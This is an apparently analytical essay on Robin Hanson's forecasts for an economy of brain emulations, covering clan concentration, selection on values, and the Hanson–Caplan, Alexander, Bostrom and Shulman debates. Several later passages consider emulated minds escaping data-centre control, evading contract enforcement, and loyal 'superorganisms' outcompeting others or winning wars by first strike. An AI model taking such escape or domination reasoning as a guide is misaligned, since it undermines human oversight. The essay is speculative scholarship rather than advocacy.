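
Hanson's estimates of clan numbers match very different rows of the table. Even at a = 2, where the largest clan has less than 2 percent of the population, most ems could belong to fewer than 300 clans. His 1994 suggestion that a few dozen uploads might fill nearly every niche is close to the bottom row, where the 24 largest clans have 98 percent of the ems. If no clan exceeds a third of the total, as he guessed, a cannot be much below 0.7, where the effective number of clans is about 7.

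In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes the difference between family names and firms to whether members share their luck. People called Smith mostly succeed or fail separately, so their good and bad years cancel out. Suppose each of a million people gains or loses about 10 percent in a year. If their luck is independent, the group's total changes by only about 0.01 percent. If one event hits them all, such as a scandal that ruins the name, the total changes by 10 percent. Hanson expects clans to become so unequal because a common reputation would make them more like firms than families.

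Hanson also compares an occupation to a product category, with a few clans leading each occupation as a few brands lead each category. His evidence comes from *Some Empirical Regularities in Market Shares* (Kohli and Sah, 2006), which covers 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods in 91 categories. Hanson counted 48 categories with a statistically significant estimate of the tail power, and 83 percent of those estimates were below 1. The largest market share of any brand was 75 percent.

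The tail power alone exaggerates how far ahead the leading brands are. Kohli and Sah fitted market shares to (c + r)^(−b), where b corresponds to 1/a and c is an offset that flattens or steepens the top of the ranking. In one food category with 21 brands, b is 3.35. Without an offset, the leading brand would be about ten times the size of the second, but c is nearly 17, so the leader is only 20 percent larger. In another 21-brand category, b is 0.75, but c is negative and the leader is almost three times the size of the second. The bottom row of the table is therefore too extreme for many of the markets it is meant to represent.

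*Category–level drivers of the market share–rank power law relationship* covers 790 categories of packaged goods and finds that market shares are more equal where products sell in high volumes or are often on promotion, and less equal where prices are high. Shoppers' different tastes also keep small brands in business. But an employer who can get the same contract from two lawyers has less reason to care which of them drafts it, so the leading clan in an occupation might win a larger share of its market than the leading brand of cereal does.

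The economy could be fairly diverse even if a few clans dominated each occupation. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations whose sizes follow Zipf's law, and that clans divide each of them as in the bottom row of the table. If no clan works in more than one occupation, the largest clan has about 8 percent of all ems and the effective number of clans is 85. If the same clans finish in the same order in every occupation, the largest has 61 percent and the effective number is 2.5. Hanson's limit of a third lies between these cases. The actual concentration would depend on how often the same person is best at different jobs, and nobody has good evidence on that for people at the extreme top of the range. Hanson lists a much larger number of viable clans among the variations on his scenario.

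### How quickly the winners would pull ahead

A small advantage in growth takes a long time to matter, even in an economy that doubles every month. Suppose two clans start at the same size, and one grows by a factor of 2.06 each month while the other grows by a factor of 2. The faster clan gains 3 percent on its rival every month. After two years, which is as long as Hanson expects the era to last, it is about twice as large as its rival (1.03^24). If it began as one of 1,000 clans of equal size, it would need more than 19 years to make up half the population.

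Luck could separate clans faster than that. Suppose each clan's capital rises or falls by about 10 percent a month relative to the average, by chance. After two years, the luckiest of 1,000 clans would have about five times as much capital as the median clan. But it would own less than half a percent of all clan capital, and the effective number of clans would still be nearly 800.

These calculations fit the modest prediction in *Variations*, a late chapter of the book, that the top few clans slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital. Hanson gives three causes: new tweaks to em minds, random drift in each clan's capital, and better knowledge of which clans suit which jobs. He was less sure whether the best clan would draw further ahead of the second best in productivity. When a reader of the blog asked about this, he said that many factors pulled in opposite directions.

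Price competition at subsistence works much faster. Suppose the second-best lawyer charges $2 an hour, exactly what it costs to run her. The best lawyer does the same work in 3 percent less time, so she can charge $1.94 for what her rival does in an hour. The second-best lawyer would lose 6 cents an hour at that price, and she has no spare income to cut. Unless somebody subsidizes her, she drops out as soon as employers switch, whereas the same advantage took two years to double a clan's relative size.

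Employers would first have to notice a difference of 3 percent, which is hard with human workers. If the time a lawyer takes varies by about 20 percent from one contract to the next, an employer would need roughly 350 contracts from each of two lawyers to tell with reasonable confidence which is faster. That could be years of work for a human. But an employer could have 350 copies of each lawyer do one contract apiece and know the same day.

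So the number of competing clans would probably fall quickly at first and then slowly. Most people scanned for a common job would lose it to somebody slightly better, perhaps within weeks. The surviving clans would be ones that do different work, or that employers want in the same team, and these can grow without driving each other out. Among them, a lead of a few percent would make little difference before the era ended.

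### Fewer ems running faster

All this assumes that the em economy needs a great many ems, and it might not. An employer with enough processors for a thousand ems could instead run one em a thousand times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours to understand and then 10,000 hours of work. If a thousand ems each study it and then do ten hours of work, they use 110,000 hours in total. One fast em would need only 10,100 hours and wouldn't have to coordinate with anyone. If most work were like this, a data centre might contain only a few very fast ems, and the huge clans would never appear.

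However, ems can copy what they have understood. An em could study the project for 100 hours and then split into a thousand copies who each work ten hours, which also comes to 10,100 hours. The single fast em still has an advantage when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof, or when copies would waste time fitting their results together. Copies do better when the work has to happen in many places at once.

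Speed also gets more expensive at some point, because the processors have to exchange signals. If the simulated brain is divided into small cubes with a processor for each, halving the sides of the cubes gives eight times as many processors. Each has an eighth of the cells but a quarter of the surface, so the traffic per cell doubles. Eventually the processors spend most of their time waiting for each other. Very fast ems would also find it harder to work together. The 15-kilometre limit on comfortable meetings between kilo-ems shrinks to 15 metres at a million times human speed.

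Even if the objection is right about the number of ems, it does little to weaken the argument about clans. Suppose the economy needs as much work as ten billion people could do at human speed. Ten million kilo-ems could supply it, and so could 10,000 ems running a million times faster than a human. Split among 1,000 equal clans, that is 10,000 members per clan in the first case and ten in the second, and in both cases each clan would do as much work as ten million people. Training would still be cheaper for a clan that sells more hours of work, however few minds it runs at once, and the best worker could still take every vacancy.

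## Which minds and values copying would favour

An em would need more than skill to get a job. Her copyability, meaning how far she tends to multiply, depends on at least five things: how productive she is, whether she agrees to be copied, how little pay and how short a life she will accept, whether she repays her loans, and whether people with money choose to finance her hardware.

A mind can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose Ann, Bill and Carol are em lawyers whose hardware costs $2 an hour each. Ann drafts one contract an hour and wants no pay beyond that cost, so she can charge as little as $2 a contract. Bill drafts 1.3 an hour but wants an extra dollar an hour for himself, so he has to charge at least $2.31. Carol drafts 1.1 an hour and wants an extra ten cents an hour, so she can charge as little as $1.91. Carol gets the work, although Bill is faster and Ann asks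 for less an hour.

Suppose one in ten of Carol's copies runs off without paying for its hardware. Her lenders must recover the cost of ten copies from nine, so each of the nine owes $2.22 an hour and her price rises to $2.11. Ann can then undercut her, provided some investor has heard of Ann and paid to scan her. Otherwise, Carol keeps the work despite the defaults.

Some minds might be copied without their consent. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an em, they could make millions more and torture them into working. In *The Future of Slavery*, he similarly argued that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive slave could fill every slave job.

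Employers may have to give up some skill to get the attitude they want, but less than one might expect. On Hanson's assumptions about talent, and if attitude is unrelated to ability, when one person in ten has the desired attitude, the best person who has it is about 8 percent less productive than the best person overall. The loss is 16 percent if one in 100 has it and 23 percent if one in 1,000 does.

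Some attitudes are worth far more than that, such as a willingness to make spurs, which may cut costs by half or more. Even if only one person in 1,000 were comfortable making spurs, those people would get nearly all the work that suits them, and even the most talented lawyer would lose that work if she objected. But an attitude that saves an employer 5 percent decides who gets the job only if at least a quarter of people have it. If it is rarer, the employer does better to hire for talent instead.

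### How falling wages would change values

Hanson's 1994 argument about values began with ordinary families. If children inherit their parents' values, over enough generations those values should shift towards whatever supports the largest population the technology allows. On this view, people like comfort, leisure and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors leave descendants. Europe's falling population would be a temporary result of rapid change. People also pick up values from outside the family, but Hanson argued that they can also inherit a resistance to outside ideas.

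Human generations are too long for selection to have much effect on values while the economy changes so quickly. Ems multiply much faster, and a copy starts with exactly the values of the em it was copied from, whereas a child may reject its parents' values.

Hanson expected falling wages to be the first selection pressure. As pay drops, ems who want more than the going rate stop making copies, while those who value life even when it is hard keep copying themselves. The shift could be quick. If one em in 100 is willing to go on copying, and those ems double every month while the number of others stays the same, the willing ems become the majority in the seventh month.

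Investors could speed up this selection by looking ahead. A lender wants borrowers who will still be content to work and repay after wages fall further, so Hanson expected lenders to seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values. The first people scanned might therefore be unusual even before ems began competing.

Investors might also try to change an em's values with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, restarting from the same saved copy after each attempt. Hanson did not advocate this, but he thought somebody would do it if it worked. He suspected that ordinary human variety would make such methods unnecessary. He wrote that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart, and he expected members of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different.

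Over many rounds of copying, the lineages with the highest long-term return on their investments, including new copies, new skills and leisure, would win. Ems who copy themselves because they like having copies would do well at first but eventually lose to these lineages, as would ems who are reluctant to copy themselves.

Suppose a well-run family doubles each month. A shy family leaves some profitable copies unmade and grows by a factor of 1.9, so after two years it has 29 percent of the well-run family's wealth. A third family likes company and starts with twice as many copies as the well-run one, but some of them earn less than they cost to run, so it grows by a factor of only 1.8. The well-run family overtakes it in the seventh month and has about six times as many members after two years.

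Hanson therefore did not expect ems to become as poor as possible. He expected them to give up "frills", meaning spending that does not pay for itself in the long run, but not holidays that make them work better.

Hanson also expected attitudes to death and risk to change. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 and has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. Nine times out of ten, it runs out of money and loses its hardware. A family that makes 100 such copies can expect to double its money, so families that refuse because they dread the roughly ninety deaths fall behind. He thought selection would favour ems who find such an ending no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk.

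Ems would still refuse some gambles. Hanson wrote in a footnote that selection should favour roughly logarithmic values over short periods, which treat a tripling of wealth and a fall to a third as equal and opposite. Suppose a family stakes everything each month on an even chance of tripling its wealth or losing three quarters of it. The average result is a gain of more than 60 percent, but one win and one loss leave the family with three quarters of what it had. If it keeps playing, it will almost certainly ruin itself. An em with logarithmic values would refuse this bet but still send out the 100 copies, because gains and losses average out across them.

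Hanson suggests that the desire for children might be the hardest to change because it is deeply ingrained. Raising a new mind from infancy would be a poor investment compared with copying an adult.

According to Hanson, once the ems with the most extreme values are dominant, values can change further only as fast as minds drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances. This is because copying can only multiply attitudes that somebody already has.

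The era may also be too short for selection to remove mildly costly tastes. Selection against people who refuse to be copied could take less than a year, but a clan whose tastes slowed its growth by 1 percent a month would still have 79 percent of its rivals' wealth at the end of a two-year era. Price competition could remove a costly taste sooner, unless the clan had a big enough lead in productivity to pay for it.

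### A model of natural selection on preferences

Hanson supported his general claim about evolution with a model from *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, by the economists Hansson and Stuart (1990). In the model, people's choices about work, saving and consumption determine whether the population grows or shrinks, and natural selection acts on the preferences behind those choices. If some people give up so much food for leisure that they leave fewer descendants, their preferences become rarer with each generation. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain.

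Hansson and Stuart found that the people who survive this process act as if they gave the well-being of every future generation as much weight as their own. They also follow what economists call the golden rule, saving at the rate that allows the highest consumption people can keep up forever.

In a simple textbook model where capital has an exponent of 0.3, the golden rule is to save 30 percent of output. People who save only 10 percent have about 20 percent less to live on than those who follow the rule, because they have too little capital. People who save 50 percent have about 11 percent less, because they spend too much on building and replacing capital. In a Malthusian world, a group with less to live on can support fewer people.

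The preferences that selection favours also depend on the environment. In *Natural selection and saving*, Collins explains that the model implies harsh environments favour people with a stronger taste for work and saving. These people live at low density, and each has plenty of capital.

Hanson (1997) recommended the model in *Evolved Preferences* to mailing-list readers who wondered whether their descendants would share their preferences. The model supports his view that selection favours long-term investment over reckless copying. But it describes the end state of selection and assumes that the fittest preferences eventually arise. An em economy would have perhaps a thousand founders and two years for selection to act. It would probably contain the most competitive of those founders' values, which may be far from the most competitive values possible.

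### The traits in Hanson's book

In the summary of his book, Hanson expects ems to tend to be married, religious, smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable, emotionally stable and early risers, because such people are more productive. He also expects them to be workaholics, perhaps working 12 hours of each day they experience.

The book predicts other traits and values, many of which ems could develop without having been chosen for them. Most ems have lived for 50 years or more, and Hanson expects them to be more trusting and less prone to crime because older people are. Ems are also poor, which he thinks pushes them towards the values of traditional farmers, such as honour, order, hierarchy and religion, and away from leisure, travel and variety, though he expects their attitudes to sex to remain more like those of foragers.

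Hanson based the list of productive traits on dozens of studies of ordinary workers. Most correlations between such traits and productivity are weak, but extreme selection magnifies their effects. Suppose being an early riser has a correlation of only 0.1 with productivity. If the relationship holds even at the highest levels of productivity, the most productive person in ten billion has a 74 percent chance of being more of a morning person than the median human. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance is 98 percent.

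Nobody has tested whether these relationships hold all the way up. A correlation also doesn't show that the trait itself is useful. Married people might be more productive simply because reliable people are more likely to marry. Employers would then find that many of their best ems were married, but a reliable em who stayed single would do just as well.

### Values that spread by luck

Some values would become common only because a successful founder happened to hold them. If the best contract lawyer in the world is a vegetarian, a billion copies of her will start out as vegetarians too, although her diet has nothing to do with her legal skill. This resembles the founder effect in biology, in which traits that were rare on the mainland can become common among the descendants of a few island settlers.

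The number of clans largely determines whether rare views survive. Suppose one person in 100 holds a view unrelated to productivity, and the founders are a random sample with respect to that view. The chance that none of 30 founders holds it is 0.99^30, or 74 percent, so a world of 30 clans would lose most such views. The chance falls to 5 percent with 300 founders and to about one in 23,000 with 1,000, so a world of 1,000 clans would keep nearly all of them.

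A view can survive among ems but become far more or less common than it was among humans. If a fraction p of people hold it and the effective number of clans is N, the share of ems who hold it typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/N). For a view held by half of humanity, the difference is about 2 percentage points when N is 510, 9 points when N is 34, and 32 points when N is 2.5. In the last case, a question that divides humans evenly could be almost settled among ems because of who the best few workers happened to be.

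The people scanned would not be quite a random sample. If companies scan mostly lawyers and software engineers from a few rich cities, those people's views will be common at first, whether or not the views help anyone work. Scanning different people would change which accidental values were common, but competition should still select for much the same willingness to live on little.

### Would employers choose docile workers?

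Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson has misjudged which people employers would copy. On Econlib, he asked why most ems would not be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson often reasons that ems would behave as humans do in similar situations. Caplan argued that if the humans behind the ems are nothing like ordinary people, those analogies fail and most of the details in Hanson's book are close to the opposite of the truth.

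Caplan (2016) also gave an economic reason for this. If humans owned ems, docile ones would be more profitable because their owners wouldn't have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience. Slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason, but an em's owner could copy someone who was already docile. Caplan concluded that ems would differ little from other kinds of AI, so it was silly to discuss their love lives or religion.

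In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that people have always varied in how hard they work and how submissive they are. Men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive today, and he doubted that torture would make them more productive, since threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour.

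Caplan replied that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not leave, feared execution if they failed, and built the bomb quickly. He thought ems would be even easier to threaten, because an owner who had watched dozens of copies would know exactly what each one could achieve.

The Soviet example is some evidence that terror can work on people doing complex tasks, but it doesn't show that copying would favour robot-like workers. Stalin did not select his physicists for a lack of personality, and if threats can get good work out of gifted and difficult people, an owner has less need to look for docile ones.

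Docility may not even make people productive. In his review of research on slavery, Hanson reported that docile people tend to be more agreeable, which helps in most jobs, but also more neurotic, which does not. He found that owners used complete control mainly for work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton, and gave slaves in complex jobs more freedom and a share of what they earned. He concluded that for most em jobs, an investor would gain as much from holding an em's debt as from owning the em. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that the review was too hasty and got some of its history wrong. Hanson's estimate that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population of the American South is certainly wrong, since they were nearly a third of the population of the slave states in 1860.

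Human owners would also struggle to supervise fast workers. In a comment on Econlib, Peter McCluskey calculated that an owner who checked on ordinary ems once a day would see them about once every three or four years of the ems' time, like the owner of a ship on a long voyage. The owner could employ em overseers, but someone would have to supervise them too.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first founders would volunteer only if they expected their copies to be treated well. That is a good reason to expect early founders to be independent-minded, but their choice would not protect later copies if the law changed. The argument also does not apply to founders who were already dead, such as the cryonics patients Hanson once suggested might be among the first uploads.

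Caplan's prediction depends on how much money docility would save. If one capable person in ten were docile enough, choosing only from them would reduce an owner's output by about 8 percent, even if docility itself did no harm. Savings on supervision might well exceed that loss in a warehouse, but in law or management, where workers have to notice problems nobody told them about, docility could make the loss larger.

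The two economists also tried to measure how much of the book depended on this dispute. Caplan (2016) had said that at least 90 percent of its details were wrong if employers chose robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan then put the figure at 80 percent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable judgements (63 percent) and attributed six of them to the dispute over robot-like ems. In *Hanson's Predictions*, for instance, Caplan objected to a passage about ems coping with disturbing life events because he thought doing a bad job for their creators would be what mainly disturbed them. Without those six, Hanson would be wrong about a third of the time by Caplan's standard. Docility therefore matters a great deal for the book's account of private life, but much less for wages or the number of clans.

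### Would ems lose the parts of life that don't pay?

In his review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander worried more about what employers would do to the copies than about whom they would copy. He pointed out that stimulants already help people concentrate, and that most of their drawbacks would disappear for a mind with no body and a saved backup. Employers could keep every em permanently focused, suppress its interest in sex, and control the reward centres of its brain so that it wanted only to finish the task.

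Alexander saw such a world as a step towards what he called the Ascended Economy, an idea he drew from the writer Nick Land. In this economy, companies run by algorithms make batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other companies run by algorithms. The economy grows very fast but benefits nobody. Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between this economy and a world of fully tweaked ems.

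In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated how useful human habits are. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, even when they are already motivated. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and people who ignore office politics often lose out to people who don't. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships. He cited Alexander himself, who had a demanding job as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays in his spare time, as the kind of person who would be worth copying unchanged in an em economy. He offered no assurances about the long term, but he could not see thoughtless workers being the most productive early on.

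Hanson is probably right about managers and researchers, but he is less convincing about spurs, which he expects to do most of the work. A spur who exists for an hour has little use for office politics and no time to fall in love. Employers might therefore keep a small number of ems with full lives, copy them each morning, and tweak the copies to concentrate for an hour. Most em experience would then match Alexander's prediction, even if every clan still included some ems like those Hanson describes.

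Clans would also be under pressure to accept small improvements. A commenter on Hanson's reply noted that an em who did the same work with 10 percent less processing power could take over an industry. That is more than three times the best person's lead over the second best in a trade, so a clan that refused such a tweak would lose its work. The argument between Hanson and Alexander therefore depends on how many useful tweaks engineers can find without understanding the brain.

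Nick Bostrom goes further in his Mindless Outsourcers scenario, where engineers separate the modules of uploaded minds and connect them to one another. An upload might decide she doesn't need to know arithmetic when she can rent a module for it, and then that she doesn't need to be good with words or make her own decisions. Uploads who still did everything themselves would gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and sophisticated society in which nobody is conscious.

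Bostrom did not claim this would happen. He accepted that modules might work well together only in groups about as complex as a human mind, but saw no good reason to be confident of this limit. Hanson thinks minds are too complex to take apart so easily, and that ems are unlikely to lose any major human ability completely, though they may be less inclined towards art, sex or parenting. In 1994 he said that splitting or merging minds would end the upload era, so his forecast and Bostrom's scenario may describe different periods.

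In Bostrom's other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, which requires no new kind of mind, workers remain conscious but competition leaves them with nothing except repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom doubted that play would survive as a way of showing off, as a peacock's tail does, because copying needs no courtship and an auditor could verify an em's qualities with less effort than the em would need to display them. Hanson partly agrees. He expects ems to show off less than humans do, since they are poorer and already know one another's clans well. The scenario could begin with only a few people willing to give up leisure, so Bostrom thought preventing it would require a single worldwide authority.

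Work without play might still be pleasant for the people doing it. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun* (2017), an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned readers not to judge an em's life by imagining themselves in it. According to a summary in *Superintelligence 18*, employers would probably select people who like working, and happiness might help them work harder. Hanson similarly argues that productive people tend to be happier. But selection for low pay would also favour miserable people who would still rather exist than not. A lender would have no reason to prefer happy people unless they worked better.

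### Putting pleasure off

People who want more from life than work might keep up with those who don't by postponing the other things they want. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term future, made this argument about space in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagined two civilisations expanding into an empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed and create the happy lives later.

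An em who loves music could work as hard as anyone, invest what she earned, and leave the music until the competition was over. Until then she would behave just like an em who cared only about work, so competition would not favour either of them. How their clans eventually spent their money could then depend on the founders' accidental tastes.

Postponing a value until the competition is over works only if the competition ends. Competition for unclaimed stars ends when none are left, but an em economy might go straight from one race to the next, and an em who kept putting off music would never hear any. Her clan's taste for music would also have to last for about two thousand subjective years. Some values can't be postponed. An em who thinks it wrong to make a copy that will be gone by evening has to act on that belief every working day, and she loses the work to somebody who doesn't mind.

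## Whether a clan would act as one

A million copies of one contract lawyer could hold most of the jobs in her trade and still have no more influence as a group than left-handed lawyers have today. They would gain power as a group only by acting together, such as by holding out for the same fee or guaranteeing each other's debts.

In 1994 Hanson left open whether copies of the same mind would act together, writing that some families of copies might be very loyal and others might fight constantly. In the chapter summaries of his later book, he instead expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or an identical twin. Clans would therefore borrow, accept legal liability, bargain over pay, shop and take part in politics as single units.

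Carol, the em lawyer whose copies sometimes ran off without paying for their hardware, could benefit from such a clan. If the clan guaranteed its members' loans, the honest copies would still have to pay for the defaults. But the clan would have a reason to prevent them, and it knows better than any bank what tempts Carol's copies to default. If it cut defaults from one in ten to one in 100, the cost of hardware would fall from $2.22 an hour to $2.02. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested lending to a copy family as a whole, or refusing loans to any em whose copy had defaulted on purpose. He added in a footnote that courts could hold every copy responsible for what any one of them did, and that families could insure themselves against the fines.

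Somebody would have to run the clan. Hanson expects clans to keep their members from arguing or competing with one another, and he expects selection in the em world to favor personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves. A brilliant lawyer who hates taking orders from people like herself would make a poor clan founder.

A loyal clan would also worry everybody else. Hanson thinks clan nepotism would be a bigger problem for ems than family nepotism is for us, and that they would need strong policies to suppress it. An accountant who audits a copy of herself has a motive to overlook errors, and she may also fail to notice them because she would have made the same ones. Hanson expects ems to rely less on professional experts for this reason. He compares em clans to the family clans of the farming era, which industrial societies had to weaken so that people would move to new jobs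 and deal fairly with strangers. Em firms and cities would likewise avoid depending too heavily on one clan. A clan whose members reliably favour each other would therefore probably get fewer positions of trust.

### One cent less

Suppose the lawyer's clan charges $2.06 an hour, the most it can ask before clients switch to the second-best clan, and hardware costs $2 an hour. Work is slow, and one copy faces deletion because nobody will hire her at $2.06. She offers to work for $2.05 and takes a client from another copy, who then offers $2.04. After six such offers, the fee is $2 and the clan's surplus is gone.

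The Overcoming Bias reader who raised this objection imagined an auction each time a processor becomes available. Some em will always bid everything she can earn, because she would rather do that than not run, so the price rises to her whole wage. One such defector is enough to push the price that high. The reader added that her copies would gain little from her defection, because they too would have to spend their whole wage to run.

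Hanson's reply was that clans would bind their members by contract, because any clan that didn't would go bankrupt. If the lawyer has a thousand copies, five of the six cents go toward her training. A clan whose members undercut each other never earns back the cost of training, so nobody will finance its next round.

This explains why undisciplined clans would disappear if some clans were disciplined, but not how any clan would become disciplined. The reader had asked why an em would keep a contract that required her to die, and what she could lose by breaking it. The clan would be very unlikely to buy computer time to torture her. If no clan could enforce its contracts, employers might have to train lawyers at their own expense or hire less trained ones.

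Enforcement looks easier if courts go after the client and the data centre instead of the em. A defector needs hardware to run on and somebody to pay her, and a court can fine whoever provides either, as courts now fine companies that use unlicensed software. Hanson expects ems to be able to verify who they are dealing with, so a client could not easily claim ignorance. But these fines would not stop a defector who escapes to a place where courts don't enforce such contracts. If each copy has an independent one in a million chance of escaping, a clan of a million has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one member, who can then be copied to fill every job there.

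A clan could also give its members something to lose. Suppose it sets aside one cent for each hour a copy works, or $1,000 over a career of 100,000 hours. If savings grow as fast as an economy that doubles every month, $1,000 yields about $690 a month without shrinking, enough to keep the copy running at nearly half human speed indefinitely. A lawyer near the end of her career would be foolish to risk that for a few more contracts. If she left the clan, she would also lose access to what it has learned about people like her. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines clans with their own schools and stores of advice, fitted to one temperament, and suggests that the prospect of losing them would be an enormous deterrent to leaving.

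But a copy made in the morning and ended that night would earn only about ten cents towards her pension. Since Hanson expects such short-lived copies to do most of the work, clans would have to control them in some other way. The simplest way is physical, since a spur runs on a machine that somebody else controls and can't leave it without an accomplice. The reader foresaw this answer too, and objected that it would require a level of data security nobody has ever achieved, and that the data would also be a clever mind trying to escape.

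A clan that kept its surplus would still have to decide who owned it. Another reader pointed out that if a share of the wage goes to the clan, whoever controls the clan can spend it, and might not spend it on leisure for its workers. Hanson agreed that it wasn't obvious how clans would use the money. He thought members would have the best chance of really controlling their organization in a clan, because they are so similar.

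The reader doubted that efficient clans would share control evenly. When an important new technology appears, the cheapest way for a clan to learn it may be to train one member, switch off all the others, and make new copies of the trained one. If every member has an equal say and an ordinary fear of death, they will vote against this plan and lose business to a clan where a few copies decide for the rest. On this view, competition could produce clans that act as one even against their members' wishes, as a conscript army does.

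### Members who would vote to be deleted

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) called a group of related ems a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argued that this readiness would make them far more productive than ems who care mainly about themselves.

Part of the gain comes from running only copies that are rested and alert. People's output varies a great deal with fatigue, boredom and distraction, and they do no work while asleep. A superorganism would save an em's state regularly and pick the one in which she worked best. For each short task, it would run a new copy from that state and delete her when she finished. Suppose an ordinary em works ten hours in every 24 and averages half her best rate. Her processor then produces the equivalent of five hours of her best work a day. Running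 a series of hour-long copies, each starting at her peak, it could produce up to 24 hours' worth, nearly five times as much. For a task that takes longer to understand, the group could let one copy study it, save her state again, and split the rest of the work among copies made from that new state.

Shulman thought the gains from experiments in training might matter even more. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. Suppose the results of 1,000 copies vary with a standard deviation of 5 percent, and half of that variance is luck on the day of the test. The top scorer will do about 16 percent better than average on the test and about 8 percent better afterwards, which is more than twice the typical starting lead of the best clan in a trade. The group could then copy her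 and repeat the process. It could also try software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery, though most of these changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

These experiments would not strictly require anyone to die. If the workers run at a thousand times human speed, the 999 unsuccessful copies could retire at human speed and together cost about as much as one worker. Retiring hour-long copies this way would be expensive. Each processor would turn out a thousand of them in about six weeks of the worker's own time, and from then on its retirees would cost more than the worker. So a clan would gain most from its members' willingness to be deleted when tasks are short. Hanson already expects ems to accept being deleted when they are spurs, without any special devotion to the clan.

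Devotion better explains how a superorganism could avoid the problem of the one-cent discount. A group that improves an em gains little if she then multiplies until her wage falls to subsistence. Patents might help, but Shulman expected the temptation to pirate ems to be far stronger than it is for software today, because companies spend so much more on labour than on software. Members who all want what the group wants would limit their own numbers without a court forcing them to.

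Shulman also described how such members might arise. An em who makes two copies and cares equally about both will want them to care equally about each other. So even an em who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to train her copies to be loyal to one another.

### Stopping values from drifting

Copies who start out loyal may not stay loyal, because they have different experiences. Shulman proposed testing one em thoroughly, with staged situations and direct observation of her software, and then copying only that state. Each copy would work for a short time, and a fresh one would replace her before her values could change. A group could then staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of people who all held the same views.

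Replacing copies often from a saved state could keep their values much closer together. Suppose an em's values wander at random, so that the typical gap between two copies grows with the square root of the time since they separated. Copies who are replaced every day would then be about 170 times closer in their values than copies who had lived apart for 80 years. But the group must update the saved state from time to time to learn anything new, and each update brings some drift. The members would still agree with one another, but after enough updates they might share values their founder would have hated.

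In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objected that this method would slow innovation. Copies in different jobs learn different things, and it may be hard to merge that learning into one mind. The group would have to choose a single version to copy, and the em who is best on average may be much worse at each job than the specialist she replaces. Keeping a separate version for each job would solve that problem, but the specialists would drift apart again because they would be living different lives.

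### Loyalty or contracts

Shulman argued that at subsistence wages, a group with even a modest productivity advantage could outbid other ems for their processors and so grow in number. He concluded that superorganisms would soon make up most of the em population unless a government intervened.

Hanson's answer was that ems could get most of the same gains from property rights, contracts and trade. For thousands of years, farmers faced starvation if their land yielded too little, and more efficient farmers took over from them. This didn't require farmers to love their replacements. Unlike farmers, ems can agree to the terms of a copy's life before she exists. The lawyer might accept that a copy will start with certain resources and end when she can no longer pay her way. Selection would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but Hanson thought this would take much less selection than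 producing people devoted to a superorganism. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect them from other clans, and applying the same law within a clan would take little extra effort.

He also doubted that shared values would be easy to achieve. Evolution and culture have long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams, so pushing us further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Successful species and organizations share values closely on a small scale, but much less on a large one. Hanson concluded that em groups with shared values might at most be somewhat larger than today's, though he allowed that copies of one intensely trained worker could coordinate a bit more easily.

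Hanson is persuasive about ordinary work, where a contract agreed in advance can replace much of the need for loyalty. But an em can consent to her deletion and later change her mind, and then someone has to enforce the contract. Shulman was most interested in situations where no court can do that, such as piracy, politics and war. A clan whose members kept their promises without supervision would have an advantage there, even if its contracts were no better than its rivals'.

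In his most extreme example, whichever of two powers attacks first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ems who care about themselves would each face a 90 percent chance of death, so they would be very unlikely to attack. A superorganism could treat the losses as no worse than its everyday deletions, then use the spoils to build new hardware and replace its dead.

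The two powers are less different than the example suggests. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so a selfish em with a safe backup might lose very little, provided someone would pay to run it. A superorganism would care about its machines even if it didn't mourn its members. If the retaliation destroyed 90 percent of its machines, any third power that had started at the same size and stayed out of the war would now be ten times as large as the victor.

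### Who would agree to be replaced?

Some people already hold views that would make deletion easier to accept. Shulman cited the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, not being the same person in some deeper sense. He also cited the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked philosophers whether a traveller survives a teletransporter that destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer towards death.

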